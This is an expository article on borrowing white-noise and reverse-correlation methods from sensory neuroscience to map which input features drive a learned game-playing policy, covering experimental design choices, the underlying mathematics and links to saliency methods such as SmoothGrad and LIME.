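# Using methods for mapping sensory neurons to find what drives a learned policy

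## How neuroscientists map a neuron, and why the method might suit a policy

Reverse correlation, or white-noise analysis, is a family of methods for finding out what a sensory neuron responds to. The experimenter presents random stimuli, records when the neuron fires an electrical pulse (a spike), and examines the stimuli that came just before the spikes. What those stimuli have in common suggests what drives the cell. Neuroscientists have used these methods since the late 1960s, at first on hearing and later mostly on vision, and have documented many cases in which the results mislead. The procedure requires only a system that receives numbers and produces responses, so it can also run on an artificial neural network, including one that has learned to act.

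Such a network learns a policy, a function that maps an agent's observations to actions. For example, an agent might play a simple video game by sliding a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch a falling ball. One frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is heading, so the agent receives the last four frames together. If each frame has 84 by 84 grey pixels, the input is 28,224 numbers. The output is a choice between left, right and stay. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which return a single action for each state, from stochastic ones, which return a probability for every action (for example, 0.7 for left, 0.2 for stay and 0.1 for right). Training by trial, error and reward sets the network's weights, and nobody writes a rule for when to go left. Finding out which features of the input send the paddle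 left therefore requires experiment or analysis.

### The experiment on a neuron

*A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* (Chichilnisky, 2001) describes the standard version for ganglion cells, which carry visual signals from the eye to the brain as spikes. A piece of macaque retina, kept alive outside the animal, faces a computer display showing a flickering coloured checkerboard. At each step, every square takes new red, green and blue intensities, each drawn independently from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.16. Random input like this, with values independent across positions and times, is called white noise, and it contains edges, shapes or movement only by chance. Meanwhile, the apparatus records the cell's spikes and counts them in 15-millisecond bins.

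A stimulus here means everything shown on the screen recently enough to affect the cell. In one of Chichilnisky's examples, the display has 256 squares with three colour values each, and the cell is affected by the last 15 refreshes of a 75 Hz monitor, or 200 milliseconds. Each stimulus therefore consists of 11,520 numbers, a little under half as many as the game agent receives.

The experimenter takes the stretch of checkerboard that preceded each spike and averages these stretches over all the spikes. The result, called the spike-triggered average, is a brief film. A square with no influence on the cell averages out to grey, because it was bright before some spikes and dark before others, while a square whose brightening promotes spikes comes out brighter than grey. For one of Chichilnisky's cells, the frame 45 milliseconds before the spike showed a bright spot with a faint dark ring around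 it, and grey everywhere else. The pattern faded in earlier frames and was gone by about 200 milliseconds before the spike, which shows how long the cell's memory lasts.

The film is an estimate of the cell's filter, the pattern of weights by which it sums its input before responding. To turn the filter into a prediction, Chichilnisky uses what neuroscientists call a linear-nonlinear model:

R(s) = N(w · s)

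Here s is the stimulus, written as departures from the average intensity, and w is the filter, a list of weights of the same length. The product w · s is the sum of the stimulus values, each multiplied by its weight. N is a curve that converts this sum into an expected spike count. The curve can stay flat until the sum passes a threshold, and it can level off when the cell is firing as fast as it can. If the stimulus is suitable noise and the curve does not treat positive and negative sums alike, the spike-triggered average is proportional to w. The curve can then be estimated with little extra work by grouping the moments at which w · s had about the same value and averaging the spike counts within each group.

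Chichilnisky tested this simple model by building it from one noise sequence and then playing the same cell a different sequence repeatedly. On the tenth repeat, the model's typical error was 0.384 spikes per bin, compared with 0.382 for a prediction that averaged the cell's responses on the previous nine repeats. The model did less well for a second cell, with an error of 0.499 against the 0.465 achievable with many repeats. These are good results, but they come from new samples of the same kind of noise, and Chichilnisky leaves open how well the model would describe responses to very different stimuli. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, likewise treat comparison with responses to other stimuli as a separate step. That step matters for a game agent because its training frames look nothing like a flickering checkerboard.

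### Where the method came from

In work that began in 1942, before the experiments, the mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed that one could identify a nonlinear system from its response to Gaussian white noise. Marmarelis (1972) explains why in *Nonlinear Dynamic Transfer Functions for Certain Retinal Neuronal Systems*. A long enough run of noise will contain a close match to any input of finite length, so a long recording in effect tests the system on every possible input. Two systems that respond identically to white noise must therefore respond identically to every input.

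No experiment can run "long enough" for that argument to apply. The chance that a random probe matches a given stack of game frames, even if only in which pixels lie above the average and which below, is one in 2 to the power 28,224. White noise is useful in practice because of a further assumption, such as the linear-nonlinear model, that reduces the problem to finding a filter and a curve. If that assumption is badly wrong, using white noise does not correct the error.

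Wiener's own formulation expanded the response into a series of terms of rising order and was hard to apply. Marmarelis reports that computing time grew almost exponentially with the order, and that early attempts on the pupil reflex gave poor results, mainly because the pupil system itself is so noisy. Marmarelis then used a later variant, based on correlations, to build usable models of several stages of the catfish retina. The light receptors and the horizontal cells behind them were close to linear. The ganglion cells behaved like rectifiers, which pass signals of one sign and block those of the other. Marmarelis and the physiologist Ken-Ichi Naka published a white-noise analysis of a chain of neurons in *Science* the same year.

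Hearing researchers had meanwhile arrived at the averaging method through a practical problem. The averaging computers of the 1960s needed a pulse to start each sweep. De Boer and Kuyper (1968), in *Triggered Correlation*, showed that if the pulses were derived from one of the two signals under study, the computer would calculate the correlation between them. A neuron's spikes can serve as these pulses. Ringach and Shapley (2004), in *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, credit this work with bringing the technique into neuroscience, and explain that it is called reverse correlation because one starts from the response and looks backwards in time. The sum is the same as in ordinary correlation, but the calculation skips the moments when the cell was silent. Ringach and Shapley also describe how Erich Sutter, in 1975, did the averaging for a cell in a cat's visual cortex without a computer.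 Sutter played back tapes of the stimulus and the spikes, and had each spike trigger a camera so that the exposures built up on one piece of film.

The branch of this history most relevant to policies studies the choices of a whole person. Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, traces it to a graduate student in 1965 who wanted to know what in a noisy recording made a listener report a tone. The first visual version appeared in 1996. Over 1,600 trials, an observer judged whether two short lines were level or one sat a pixel higher, with random noise added to the picture each time. Ahumada then averaged the noise separately for each answer and subtracted one average from the other to get a classification image. Only one of the lines ever moved, so an ideal observer would have put weight only on that line. The image showed that this observer was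 using both, which the observer's score alone would not have shown.

### What carries over to a policy

Ringach and Shapley write that reverse correlation suits neurons that act as transducers, meaning cells that sit at a background level, respond to a stimulus in a more or less consistent way, and then return to that level. They warn that it does not apply to cells whose response depends on memory, decisions or action. This seems to rule out using the method on a policy, because a policy's function is to choose actions.

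The objection, though, is about hidden causes, not decisions as such. A cortical cell involved in a decision has activity that the stimulus did not cause, so its spikes do not line up with anything on the screen. The game agent has no such activity. Given the same four frames and weights, its network always returns the same probabilities. The network also meets the two conditions that Marmarelis lists for Wiener's theory, because its weights are frozen, so it does not change with time, and its memory is exactly four frames long. The objection still applies to policies that carry an internal memory from step to step.

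In some respects the policy fits the neuroscientists' assumptions better than neurons do. Chichilnisky's model treats each spike count as a random draw that depends on the stimulus and not on earlier spikes. Real cells violate this assumption because a cell that has just fired cannot fire again immediately, while a stochastic policy without memory satisfies it by construction. The experimenter can also read the policy's probability of choosing "left" directly, whereas a physiologist needs many repeats to estimate a firing rate.

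Trials on a network are also fast. Borji and Lin (2019) applied the method to image classifiers in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* and found that some of the averages resembled the classes. They ran a million small noise images through a large network in about two minutes on one graphics processor. Showing a retina that many frames on a 75 Hz monitor would take 3.7 hours, and Ahumada's observer completed 1,600 trials.

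An experimenter studying a policy may also have its weights and gradients, which a physiologist never has for a neuron. The gradient measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in each input value. Noise is still useful because many policies run behind an interface that returns only actions. It also measures the average slope over a region of inputs, whereas a single gradient measures the slope at one point. This follows from an identity for Gaussian input that *Single neuron computation*, by Hong, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall, uses to analyze model neurons. Applied to white noise and a policy, the identity implies that the correlation between a pixel and the probability of "left" equals the variance of the noise times the average gradient at that pixel. An experimenter with full access can compute the map both ways and check whether the results agree.

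The linear-nonlinear model may not carry over to every policy. A policy with two actions and no hidden layers is exactly a linear-nonlinear model, but a deep network is not. Chichilnisky expected a similar problem in the brain, where the model should work best early in the visual pathway, before further stages of processing. It did turn out to describe some cells in the cortex, which is mildly encouraging, but whether it describes a given policy has to be measured each time.

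### Three questions that look alike

Suppose the experiment yields a clean map for "left". Asking why the agent goes left can mean asking at least three different questions, and the map may not be enough to answer all of them.

A spike-triggered average estimates what a neuron responds to on average, over a stated range of inputs. Its counterpart would estimate the same for a policy.

Another question is what drove one particular decision. Saulières sorts methods partly by whether they explain a whole policy, a single action or a sequence of actions. Explanations of a policy and of one of its actions can differ even when the policy is simple. Suppose the agent computes 2b + 0.2c, where b is how far the ball lies to the left of the paddle and c is how much brighter than usual a lamp in the corner of the screen is. It goes left if the sum is positive and right if it is negative. A map of this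 policy correctly gives the ball ten times the weight of the lamp. But in a frame where the ball is in line with the paddle (b = 0) and the lamp is slightly brighter than usual (c = 0.5), the sum is 0.1 and the agent goes left entirely because of the lamp.

The remaining question is what computation links input to action. In 1972, Marmarelis distinguished "functional identification", which finds a system's input-output function, from "structural identification", which finds how the system computes it. Two networks with different weights can return the same action for every possible input, in which case no amount of probing can distinguish them. Even when the computation is known, the spike-triggered average may not show it. In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall (2003) tried the method on a standard model neuron that adds up its recent input, fires when the total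 reaches a threshold, and resets to zero. The weights on that input fade exponentially over about 10 milliseconds. These weights are the neuron's filter, which they knew because they had written it into the model. The spike-triggered average had a different shape and faded at a different rate, partly because each reset erases the effect of earlier input, so the average blends many shortened versions of the filter. To recover the true filter, they had to analyze only spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds without a spike, and then use methods other than averaging.

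For the two questions about inputs, the usual standard for a right answer is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names the inputs that change the output when someone intervenes on them, and no others. Suppose the ball in the game casts a shadow. The two move together in recorded play, so an average of the frames that preceded "left" will show both, even if the network ignores the shadow. Erasing one at a time separates their effects. If the probability of "left" stays at 0.7 when only the shadow is erased but drops to 0.2 when only the ball is erased, a faithful explanation marks the ball and not the shadow. Saliency maps, which score the parts of one input by their supposed importance, have to pass the same test.

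Random probing has an advantage here because every probe is an intervention. The experimenter sets each pixel independently of the others, so a pixel cannot appear on the map merely because it correlates with one that matters. But an average over pure noise is evidence only about what changes the action in pure noise. To learn whether the same pixels matter when there is a ball on the screen, the experimenter has to change them in frames that contain a ball.

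## Designing the experiment: which response to record and which noise to use

Before changing pixels in frames that contain a ball, an experimenter has to decide which response to record, what to add noise to, what kind of noise to use, how strong and how fine to make it, and whether to keep the game running meanwhile. Each decision affects how much work the experiment takes, and most also change what the map measures.

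### The response

The game agent's network outputs three numbers called logits, one per action. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. An experimenter can record the action the agent samples, its probability, or the logits. Many networks also output a value, an estimate of the reward still to come.

Some interfaces return only the drawn action. The method still works, but the random draw adds noise. Suppose the probability of "left" has a mean of 0.3 across the probes and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its variance is 0.01. The variance of the drawn action, scored 1 for left and 0 for anything else, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The number of probes needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance, so recording draws takes 21 times as many probes as recording probabilities. Both experiments converge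 on the same map, because the average of many draws is the probability. The difference in probes needed shrinks as the policy becomes more decisive, and disappears for a deterministic policy, whose probabilities are always 0 or 1.

Probabilities also change very little near 0 and 1, even when the logits change substantially. If left and right are the only serious options and left's logit is 7 higher, the probability of left is 0.9991. A probe that cuts the lead to 6 weakens the preference for left considerably, but the probability only drops to 0.9975. The difference between the two logits captures the full change. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so an experimenter who can read probabilities can calculate it. For the agent with a 0.7 chance of left and a 0.1 chance of right, the difference is ln 7, or 1.95. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing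 and Understanding Atari Agents*, mapped agents that play old console games and got sharper maps from logits than from probabilities. However, a logit map can emphasize features that shift the balance without ever changing what the agent does.

A difference between logits is a better response to record than the logit for left alone, because adding the same amount to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged, so a change in one logit may not affect the choice. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows the same problem with values in a chess position. The program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the estimated value of every move. Methods that record the value of the position, or of the chosen move, therefore mark White's queen as important. Subtracting one move's value from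 another's removes whatever the two have in common.

Puri and colleagues also want to exclude a black pawn whose removal would improve a rival bishop move without affecting the chosen one. That is reasonable for explaining what makes the chosen move good, but the pawn is part of why the program preferred that move to the rival. Recording the difference between the two moves' logits captures the pawn's effect and requires the experimenter to specify the rival move.

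Greydanus and colleagues avoid choosing a rival action by summing the squared changes in all the logits. However, Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found that the resulting maps changed little when they replaced the weights of the network's output layer with random ones. Maps that scored only the chosen action depended much more on that layer. The output layer turns the network's internal features into a preference among actions, so a map that barely depends on it is poor evidence about why the agent chose one action over another.

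Recording the value shows what makes the agent's prospects look good or bad. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues found that the policy map came to centre on the ball and paddle, while the value map highlighted the corner of the wall where the agent would tunnel through. Huber and colleagues noticed that most methods highlighted the score display, which is a good guide to how well the game is going. They did not see it highlighted in any map they looked at from Puri and colleagues' measure, which tracks the choice of action. If an agent outputs only a value for each action, the difference between two of those values can replace the logit difference.

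### What to add the noise to

The simplest probe is pure noise around a uniform grey. It contains no scene and yields a single map for the whole policy. That map may not apply during play, and the policy may respond to every probe with the same action. Borji and Lin had a similar problem when they gave a large image classifier a million noise images. More than half of its thousand classes were never assigned to any of them.

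Adding the noise to one base observation, here a real stack of four frames, gives a local map. Correlating the response with the noise gives the average gradient over the noisy inputs around that observation. The map therefore shows which changes to this scene would push the agent left, but it may not hold for other scenes.

Adding noise to many recorded observations and averaging the results restores some generality, but opposite effects can cancel. Suppose the agent moves its paddle towards the ball. Brightening a spot in the middle of the screen, as if the ball were there, pushes the agent left when the paddle is on the right and right when the paddle is on the left. The spot's effect averages to about zero across both kinds of frame, even though it influences the agent in every one.

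Jalali, Martin and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Classification Videos Reveal the Visual Information Driving Complex Real-World Speeded Decisions*. They showed people films of tennis strokes with parts hidden at random, and asked them to step to the side where the ball was going. The players' positions differed slightly between films, so before averaging, the experimenters shifted each pattern of visible regions to put the ball in the same place at the moment the racquet struck it. The same shift works for a game agent, with the ball or the paddle as the fixed point, but the experimenter has to guess which object matters. Keeping a separate map for each base observation lets the experimenter try several guesses without new probes.

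Borji and Lin tested a network that distinguishes two digits, using either pure noise or noise mixed into pictures of digits. Pure noise gave a fainter map, but it resembled the map from the mixed images. But digits in such collections are centred and roughly the same size, so a fixed map suits them far better than it suits a game with a moving ball.

### Additive noise or random windows

Additive Gaussian noise brightens or darkens every pixel by a random amount and leaves the scene in place. The identity that links the map to the average gradient holds exactly for this noise, provided the software does not clip it. Much of the screen in games is often black, and if the software clips negative brightness to zero, noise can only lighten those areas, raising their average brightness by 0.4 times the noise's standard deviation. An experimenter with direct access to the network can avoid this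 by feeding it the unclipped values.

Binary noise raises or lowers the brightness of each square by a fixed amount, like a random checkerboard. It makes better use of a limited brightness range than Gaussian noise does. If a square can change by at most 0.3 either way, binary noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, while Gaussian noise has to stay near 0.1 to keep almost all its values within the limits. However, Murray and Gold (2004) showed in *Troubles with bubbles* that the average of binary noise reproduces an observer's filter only approximately, and only when each square has a small influence on the decision. Binary noise also changes every square by the same amount every time, so it cannot reveal a policy that responds to the size of a square's change and not its direction.

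*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a different kind of probe, which hides most of a picture and reveals the rest through small holes in random places. *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information* (Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin, 2001) describes its use with faces. An observer looks at a face through a grey mask with soft-edged holes and judges, say, whether the person is smiling. The experimenter adds up the masks from the correct trials and divides the sum, place by place, by the sum of the masks from all trials. If a hole exposed the mouth on 200 trials and the observer was right on 180 of them, the mouth scores 0.9. The experimenters adjusted the number of holes to keep the overall success rate at 0.75, so a score of 0.9 marks the mouth as useful. Observers needed 15 holes on average to judge expression and 33 to identify the person.

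A policy has no correct answers, but the experimenter can weight each mask by the logit difference it produces. RISE, one of the saliency methods that Huber and colleagues tested, is similar but weights each mask by the value of the chosen action, so some saliency maps are a form of random probing.

Murray and Gold make two objections to Bubbles. One is mathematical. Take an observer who tells picture X from picture Y by applying a filter T, plus some internal noise. Additive noise yields a map proportional to T. For Bubbles, they derive

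map = u + v · [b ∗ b ∗ (T × (X − Y))]

where b is the shape of a hole, ∗ stands for blurring, × multiplies pixel by pixel, and u and v are constants. The map contains the filter only where the two pictures differ, and the hole blurs it twice. Anyone who has the additive-noise map can calculate the Bubbles map from it, but not the other way round. Bubbles often seems to need fewer trials, and Murray and Gold suspect that this is only because of the blur.

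That argument assumes a linear observer, which a deep network is not. Their other objection, that Bubbles changes which parts of the image observers use, does not depend on linearity. In an earlier experiment with additive noise, observers judged whether a pattern of four notched discs was "fat" or "thin". When the notches all faced the same way, each of the three observers relied on a single disc. Murray and Gold repeated the task with Bubbles, and all three of their observers' maps peaked at two or three discs, because only fragments were visible and people used whichever disc they could see. In the earlier experiment, when the notches faced inwards and the discs suggested the corners of a square, observers also used the blank gaps between the discs, where the square's imaginary edges ran. Bubbles could not have shown this, because a hole over a blank area exposes nothing.

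A frozen network cannot change its strategy as a person can, but it can process fragments of an image differently from the whole image. For example, an agent might take the ball's position from the newest frame and use an older frame only when the newest is hidden, but Bubbles would mark both frames. In a busier game, an agent might go left because the left side is empty. A mask in the background colour would miss that too, because it would leave the empty area unchanged.

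Murray and Gold suggest a milder version, which multiplies each pixel by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, so the whole picture stays visible. This would suit photographs better than games, because multiplying a black pixel leaves it black.

Additive noise is the better default for the agent, although part of the argument for it applies only to people. Murray and Gold argue that it leaves human strategies intact because human vision is already noisy and because people's thresholds rise in a regular way as noise increases. The game agent's network has no internal noise, so even a little added noise might change its strategy, and the experimenter has to check whether it does.

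### How strong the noise should be

Strength here means the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. If the noise is too weak, every probe produces the same action as the base observation, so recording only actions reveals nothing. Logits respond even to very weak noise, but the map then approaches the gradient at a single point, which does not show whether any nearby input would change the action. If the noise is too strong, it hides the ball, and the map describes a response to noise alone.

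To find a strength in between, the experimenter runs a few hundred probes at each of several strengths and plots how often the action changes. For example, suppose left leads right by 1.95 logits, noise of strength 0.05 gives that lead a standard deviation of 0.5, and doubling the noise strength doubles the standard deviation. The preference flips whenever the noise pushes the lead below zero.

| Noise strength | Standard deviation of the lead | Probes in which the preference flips |
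|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.6% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 40% |

These figures don't show the point at which the ball disappears. With a real network, a flip rate of 30% might mean that the ball still affects the agent's preference despite the noise, or that it no longer does. Plotting separate curves for the frames where the agent prefers left before noise is added and those where it prefers right can distinguish the two cases. If strong noise makes the network prefer left whatever the frame, the "left" frames flip 0% of the time and the "right" frames 100%. More generally, if the two rates add up to 100%, the agent prefers left equally often in both groups, so its preference no longer depends on which group the frame came from.

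The target flip rate is a matter of judgement. Experimenters who work with people usually adjust the difficulty until observers are right about three-quarters of the time. If we treat the policy's unperturbed preference as the right answer, a flip rate between 10% and 25% in both groups seems sensible by analogy.

### Pixels, patches or patterns

The noise can vary pixel by pixel, in square patches whose pixels brighten and darken together, or in larger patterns. Finer noise needs more probes. If the logit difference is a weighted sum of m independent inputs with weights of equal size, then after n probes each estimated weight is about √(n/m) times its standard error. Reaching five standard errors takes 25m probes, which is 705,600 for the agent's 28,224 pixels. Patches of 4 by 4 pixels reduce the input to 1,764 numbers, which takes 44,100 probes. In practice a few inputs probably have most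 of the weight, and those will reach five standard errors with fewer probes.

Patches also have more effect than independent pixel noise of the same strength. When 16 neighbouring pixels have equal weights, independent noise on them partly cancels, and moving them together shifts the sum four times as much. The strength curve therefore has to use the same patches as the main experiment.

Larger patches make the map less detailed. A patch larger than the ball may cover both the ball and its shadow, and the map then can't separate their effects. As a compromise, Greydanus and colleagues tested every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80-by-80 frame, which reduced the number of positions from 6,400 to 256. Jalali and colleagues warn that soft windows smear the map, so some points inside a significant region may not have been useful to the viewer.

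Noise built from patterns can be even more efficient. In *An efficient technique for revealing visual search strategies with classification images*, Tavassoli, van der Linde and colleagues used a grid of noise tiles that varied more at coarse scales than at fine ones, and needed as few as 200 trials to identify the features that people used to find simple shapes. Borji and Lin built noise from patterns that are common in the training images. The resulting maps classified digits better than maps from pixel noise did, but classified small colour photographs slightly worse. This approach also risks circularity, because an average of digit-like patterns will look somewhat like a digit whatever the network does. For a policy that nobody has mapped yet, plain patches require fewer assumptions.

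The four frames need independent noise for the map to show how the agent uses motion. But the network may respond to a patch that lights up in only one frame as if it were something moving. Jalali and colleagues had a related problem when their windows opened and closed during the film, because a new window seemed to draw the viewer's attention to it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop probing

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2020), Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues describe an agent and its environment as a loop. The state of the world depends on its previous state and the agent's last action. The observation depends on the state of the world, the agent's memory depends on its previous memory and the new observation, and the next action depends on the memory. In open-loop probing, the experimenter fixes the inputs in advance, so the agent's actions don't affect what it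 observes next. The tennis experiment was open-loop because stepping left or right did not change the ball's path. In closed-loop probing, the experimenter adds noise while the game runs, and the agent's actions still affect what it observes next.

Open-loop results are easier to interpret than results from a running game. Suppose noise at step 10 of a game makes the agent move left by mistake, and it moves right at step 15 to correct. The noise at step 10 then correlates with the action at step 15, even though the noisy frame has left the four-frame stack, because the noise changed the paddle's position. Separating such indirect effects from the direct effects of noise on the policy's input takes further analysis, especially if the policy has a memory.

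Only closed-loop probing can show what a change leads to. Déletang and colleagues tested two agents in a T-shaped maze where the type of floor always indicated which arm held the reward. Both agents found the reward on about 99% of normal runs. The researchers then placed the reward independently of the floor and let each agent finish. One still found it almost every time, but the other succeeded only about half the time because it had been following the floor. They recorded which arm the agent ended up in, which depends on several actions in a row. Their simulator can rewind a game and replay it with the same random seed, so an experimenter can run two copies that differ only in one intervention.

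### A specification for the game agent

The following design asks which changes to real frames would shift the agent's preference between left and right. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Policy | Frozen weights; four 84-by-84 frames, scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white) |
| Response | Logit for left minus logit for right. Save all three logits, so that comparisons with "stay" need no new probes |
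| Base observations | 200 four-frame stacks from 200 different games, with the ball in flight: 100 where the agent prefers left to right, 100 where it prefers right to left |
| Form of noise | Additive Gaussian, independent across patches and frames, fed to the network without clipping |
| Resolution | 4-by-4 patches: 441 per frame, 1,764 in all |
| Strength | Try 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, with 500 probes per base observation. Choose the weakest at which the preference flips in at least 10% of probes in each group, provided the two rates add up to less than 50% |
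| Number of probes | 50,000 per base observation, or 10 million in total |
| Loop | Open. Save the game state behind each base observation for later closed-loop tests |
| Maps | One per base observation, then one average aligned on the ball and another aligned on the paddle |
| Chance level | Shuffle the responses among the probes 2,000 times and recalculate each map, as Jalali and colleagues did with their trials |
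| Repeat runs | The whole experiment again at half and at double the chosen strength |

Ten million probes would take about 20 minutes at the speed Borji and Lin report for their classifier. This estimate is rough because the game frames are larger than their images and the agent's network is probably much smaller than their classifier.

If a feature appears at one noise strength but not at another, the map's label should include the strength. There may be no strength that meets both conditions, because the noise hides the ball before it changes the preference in both groups. In that case, the experimenter should keep the same thresholds and change the form of the noise, for example by moving or erasing whole objects.

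## Averaging the inputs that precede an action

Once the probes have run, the experimenter has a list of noise patterns and the policy's response to each one. The simplest way to turn the list into a map is to average the patterns that came just before a given action. For "left", this action-triggered average is

A = Σ aᵢxᵢ / Σ aᵢ

Here xᵢ is the noise in probe i, aᵢ is 1 if the policy went left and 0 otherwise, and Σ sums over all the probes. Chichilnisky uses the same formula for a neuron, with spike counts in place of aᵢ. If the policy returns probabilities, aᵢ can be the probability of going left.

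The formula does not suit a logit difference, which can be negative, because the sum at the bottom may come out close to zero. For that response the experimenter calculates a covariance instead:

C = (1/n) Σ (rᵢ − r̄)xᵢ

where n is the number of probes, rᵢ is the response to probe i and r̄ is the mean response. Where both formulas apply, they give the same pattern. If r is 1 for left and 0 otherwise, C is A multiplied by the fraction of probes on which the policy went left, apart from chance error. The classification image for left against everything else is a multiple of A too. The noise averages to zero over all the probes, so the averages for the two groups must be opposite in sign.

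The calculation takes one pass through the probes:

1. Draw a noise pattern, add it to the base observation and feed the result to the frozen policy.
2. Multiply the noise pattern by the response and add the product to a running total. Keep running totals of the noise and of the responses as well.
3. Keep separate totals for odd-numbered and even-numbered probes, which gives two half-maps for later checks.
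4. After the last probe, work out A or C from the totals.
5. Save the random seed, because the tests described below need the same probes again.

Step 2 averages only the noise, because an average of the noisy frames would show the ball from the base observation no matter what the policy did.

### Why the average recovers a filter

Suppose the policy is a linear-nonlinear model with one filter w, so that its probability of going left is N(w · x) for some curve N. Chichilnisky's proof that the average is proportional to w works by pairing up probes. It requires spherically symmetric noise, such as Gaussian white noise, in which any two probes of the same length (the square root of the sum of a probe's squared values) are equally likely.

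With two pixels and the filter w = (0.8, 0.6), the probe (1, 0) has the mirror image (0.28, 0.96) across the line along w. Both probes have length 1, so they are equally likely. Both give w · x = 0.8, so the policy goes left equally often after each. They therefore have equal weight in the average. Their components perpendicular to w cancel, so their sum is (1.28, 0.96), which is 1.6 times w. Every probe has such a mirror image, so the whole average is a multiple of w.

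*Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques* (Paninski, 2003) gives the exact conditions under which this works. The noise must be spherically symmetric, and the average of w · x over the triggering probes must differ from zero. The curve need not be continuous, so the result covers a deterministic policy that switches abruptly from one action to another. The second condition fails if the policy responds equally to a pattern and its negative, and the average of the triggering probes is then zero however strong the response. If the policy has several filters, the average is some mixture of them.

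Conversely, Paninski proved that for any noise without this symmetry, there is some curve N for which the average converges on the wrong filter. For example, suppose binary noise moves each of two squares up or down by 1, and the policy acts when 2x₁ + x₂ is above zero. The first square alone then determines whether the policy acts, so the average is (1, 0) and misses the second square's weight of 1. Gaussian noise would give a map in the correct ratio of 2 to 1. Chichilnisky notes that binary noise still works for some systems, including those whose response is exactly linear or is linear above zero and flat below it. Recorded game frames are further from symmetry than binary noise is. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, warn that with natural inputs the method gets even a single filter wrong, and whitening the average does not fix this in general.

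The proof still holds when the noise x is added to a base observation b. The policy's response is then N(w · b + w · x), which is still a one-filter model of the noise, with its curve shifted sideways. Comparing maps around different base observations therefore tests the model. If the policy has one filter, the maps should all have the same pattern and differ only in strength. An agent that follows a ball around the screen will almost certainly fail this test, because the pixels that matter move with the ball.

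### What the average measures in a deep network

When the one-filter model fails, the average still has a definite meaning, provided the noise is Gaussian. The reason is the identity that Hong and colleagues apply to Gaussian input, known as Stein's identity. For a single input x with mean zero and variance σ², it states that

E[x f(x)] = σ² E[f′(x)]

where E means the average over the noise, f is the response and f′ is its slope.

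The proof takes three steps. Write g(x) for the bell curve that gives the probability density of x. Its slope is g′(x) = −x g(x)/σ², so x g(x) can be replaced by −σ² g′(x):

E[x f(x)] = ∫ x f(x) g(x) dx = −σ² ∫ f(x) g′(x) dx

Integration by parts then moves the derivative from g to f and changes the sign:

−σ² ∫ f(x) g′(x) dx = σ² ∫ f′(x) g(x) dx = σ² E[f′(x)]

The boundary term is zero because g falls towards zero much faster than any ordinary response grows. As a check, let f(x) = x³ and σ = 1. The left side is the average of x⁴, which is 3 for a standard Gaussian, and the right side is the average of 3x², which is also 3. With many pixels, the same argument applies to each pixel while the others stay fixed, and the slope becomes the gradient.

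If f is the probability of left, then E[x f(x)] is the action-triggered average A multiplied by the overall frequency of left, P. Therefore

A = σ² × (mean gradient of the probability of left) / P

The average also gives the best linear approximation to the policy. According to *Neural Encoding II* (2000), a draft textbook chapter, the linear filter that best predicts a neuron's firing rate from white noise is the spike-triggered average multiplied by the mean rate and divided by the noise variance. The formula above can be rearranged to give the same expression for a policy, P × A/σ², which equals the mean gradient.

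The identity can fail for deterministic policies. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) states the identity and requires only that the gradient exist almost everywhere and have a finite average, which is too weak. If a policy acts whenever x exceeds 1, its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the right side of the identity is zero, but the left side is 0.242 for standard Gaussian noise. The response must also be absolutely continuous, which is true of the logits and probabilities of ordinary networks but not of a deterministic choice of action.

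A smoothed policy avoids the problem. Define p̃(b) as the probability of left averaged over all the noisy versions of b. This function is smooth even if the policy jumps, because the noise blurs the jump. Its gradient is

∇p̃(b) = E[x p(b + x)] / σ²

This follows from writing p̃(b) as an integral over noisy frames, weighted by a bell curve centred on b, and differentiating with respect to b. Only the bell curve depends on b, so the derivation doesn't require differentiating the policy. The action-triggered average around one base observation is therefore the gradient of the smoothed policy, up to a constant, even if the policy has jumps.

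### The same map under other names

Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same quantity by averaging gradients. The gradient of a network's output at a single image usually looks speckled. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply over tiny distances. When they gradually changed an image by an amount too small to see, the gradient at one pixel varied considerably, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly. They therefore added Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and averaged the gradients. By Stein's identity, this average converges on the same map as correlating the noise with the response, if both methods use the same noise and record the same output.

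Agarwal and colleagues proved the equivalence and added a third method. LIME explains a prediction by running the model on altered copies of the input and fitting a simple model to the outputs. Their variant, C-LIME, uses Gaussian noise and fits an ordinary linear model by least squares. It omits three features of standard LIME: the conversion of inputs into discrete categories, the extra weight on nearby samples and the penalty for complicated explanations. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, they show that SmoothGrad and C-LIME both converge on

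Σ⁻¹ cov(x, f(x))

With white noise, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ just divides by the variance, so the expression becomes C/σ². An action-triggered average around one frame is therefore not an independent check on a SmoothGrad map of the same frame. If the two differ by more than sampling error, the likely causes are clipped noise, a jump in the response or a bug.

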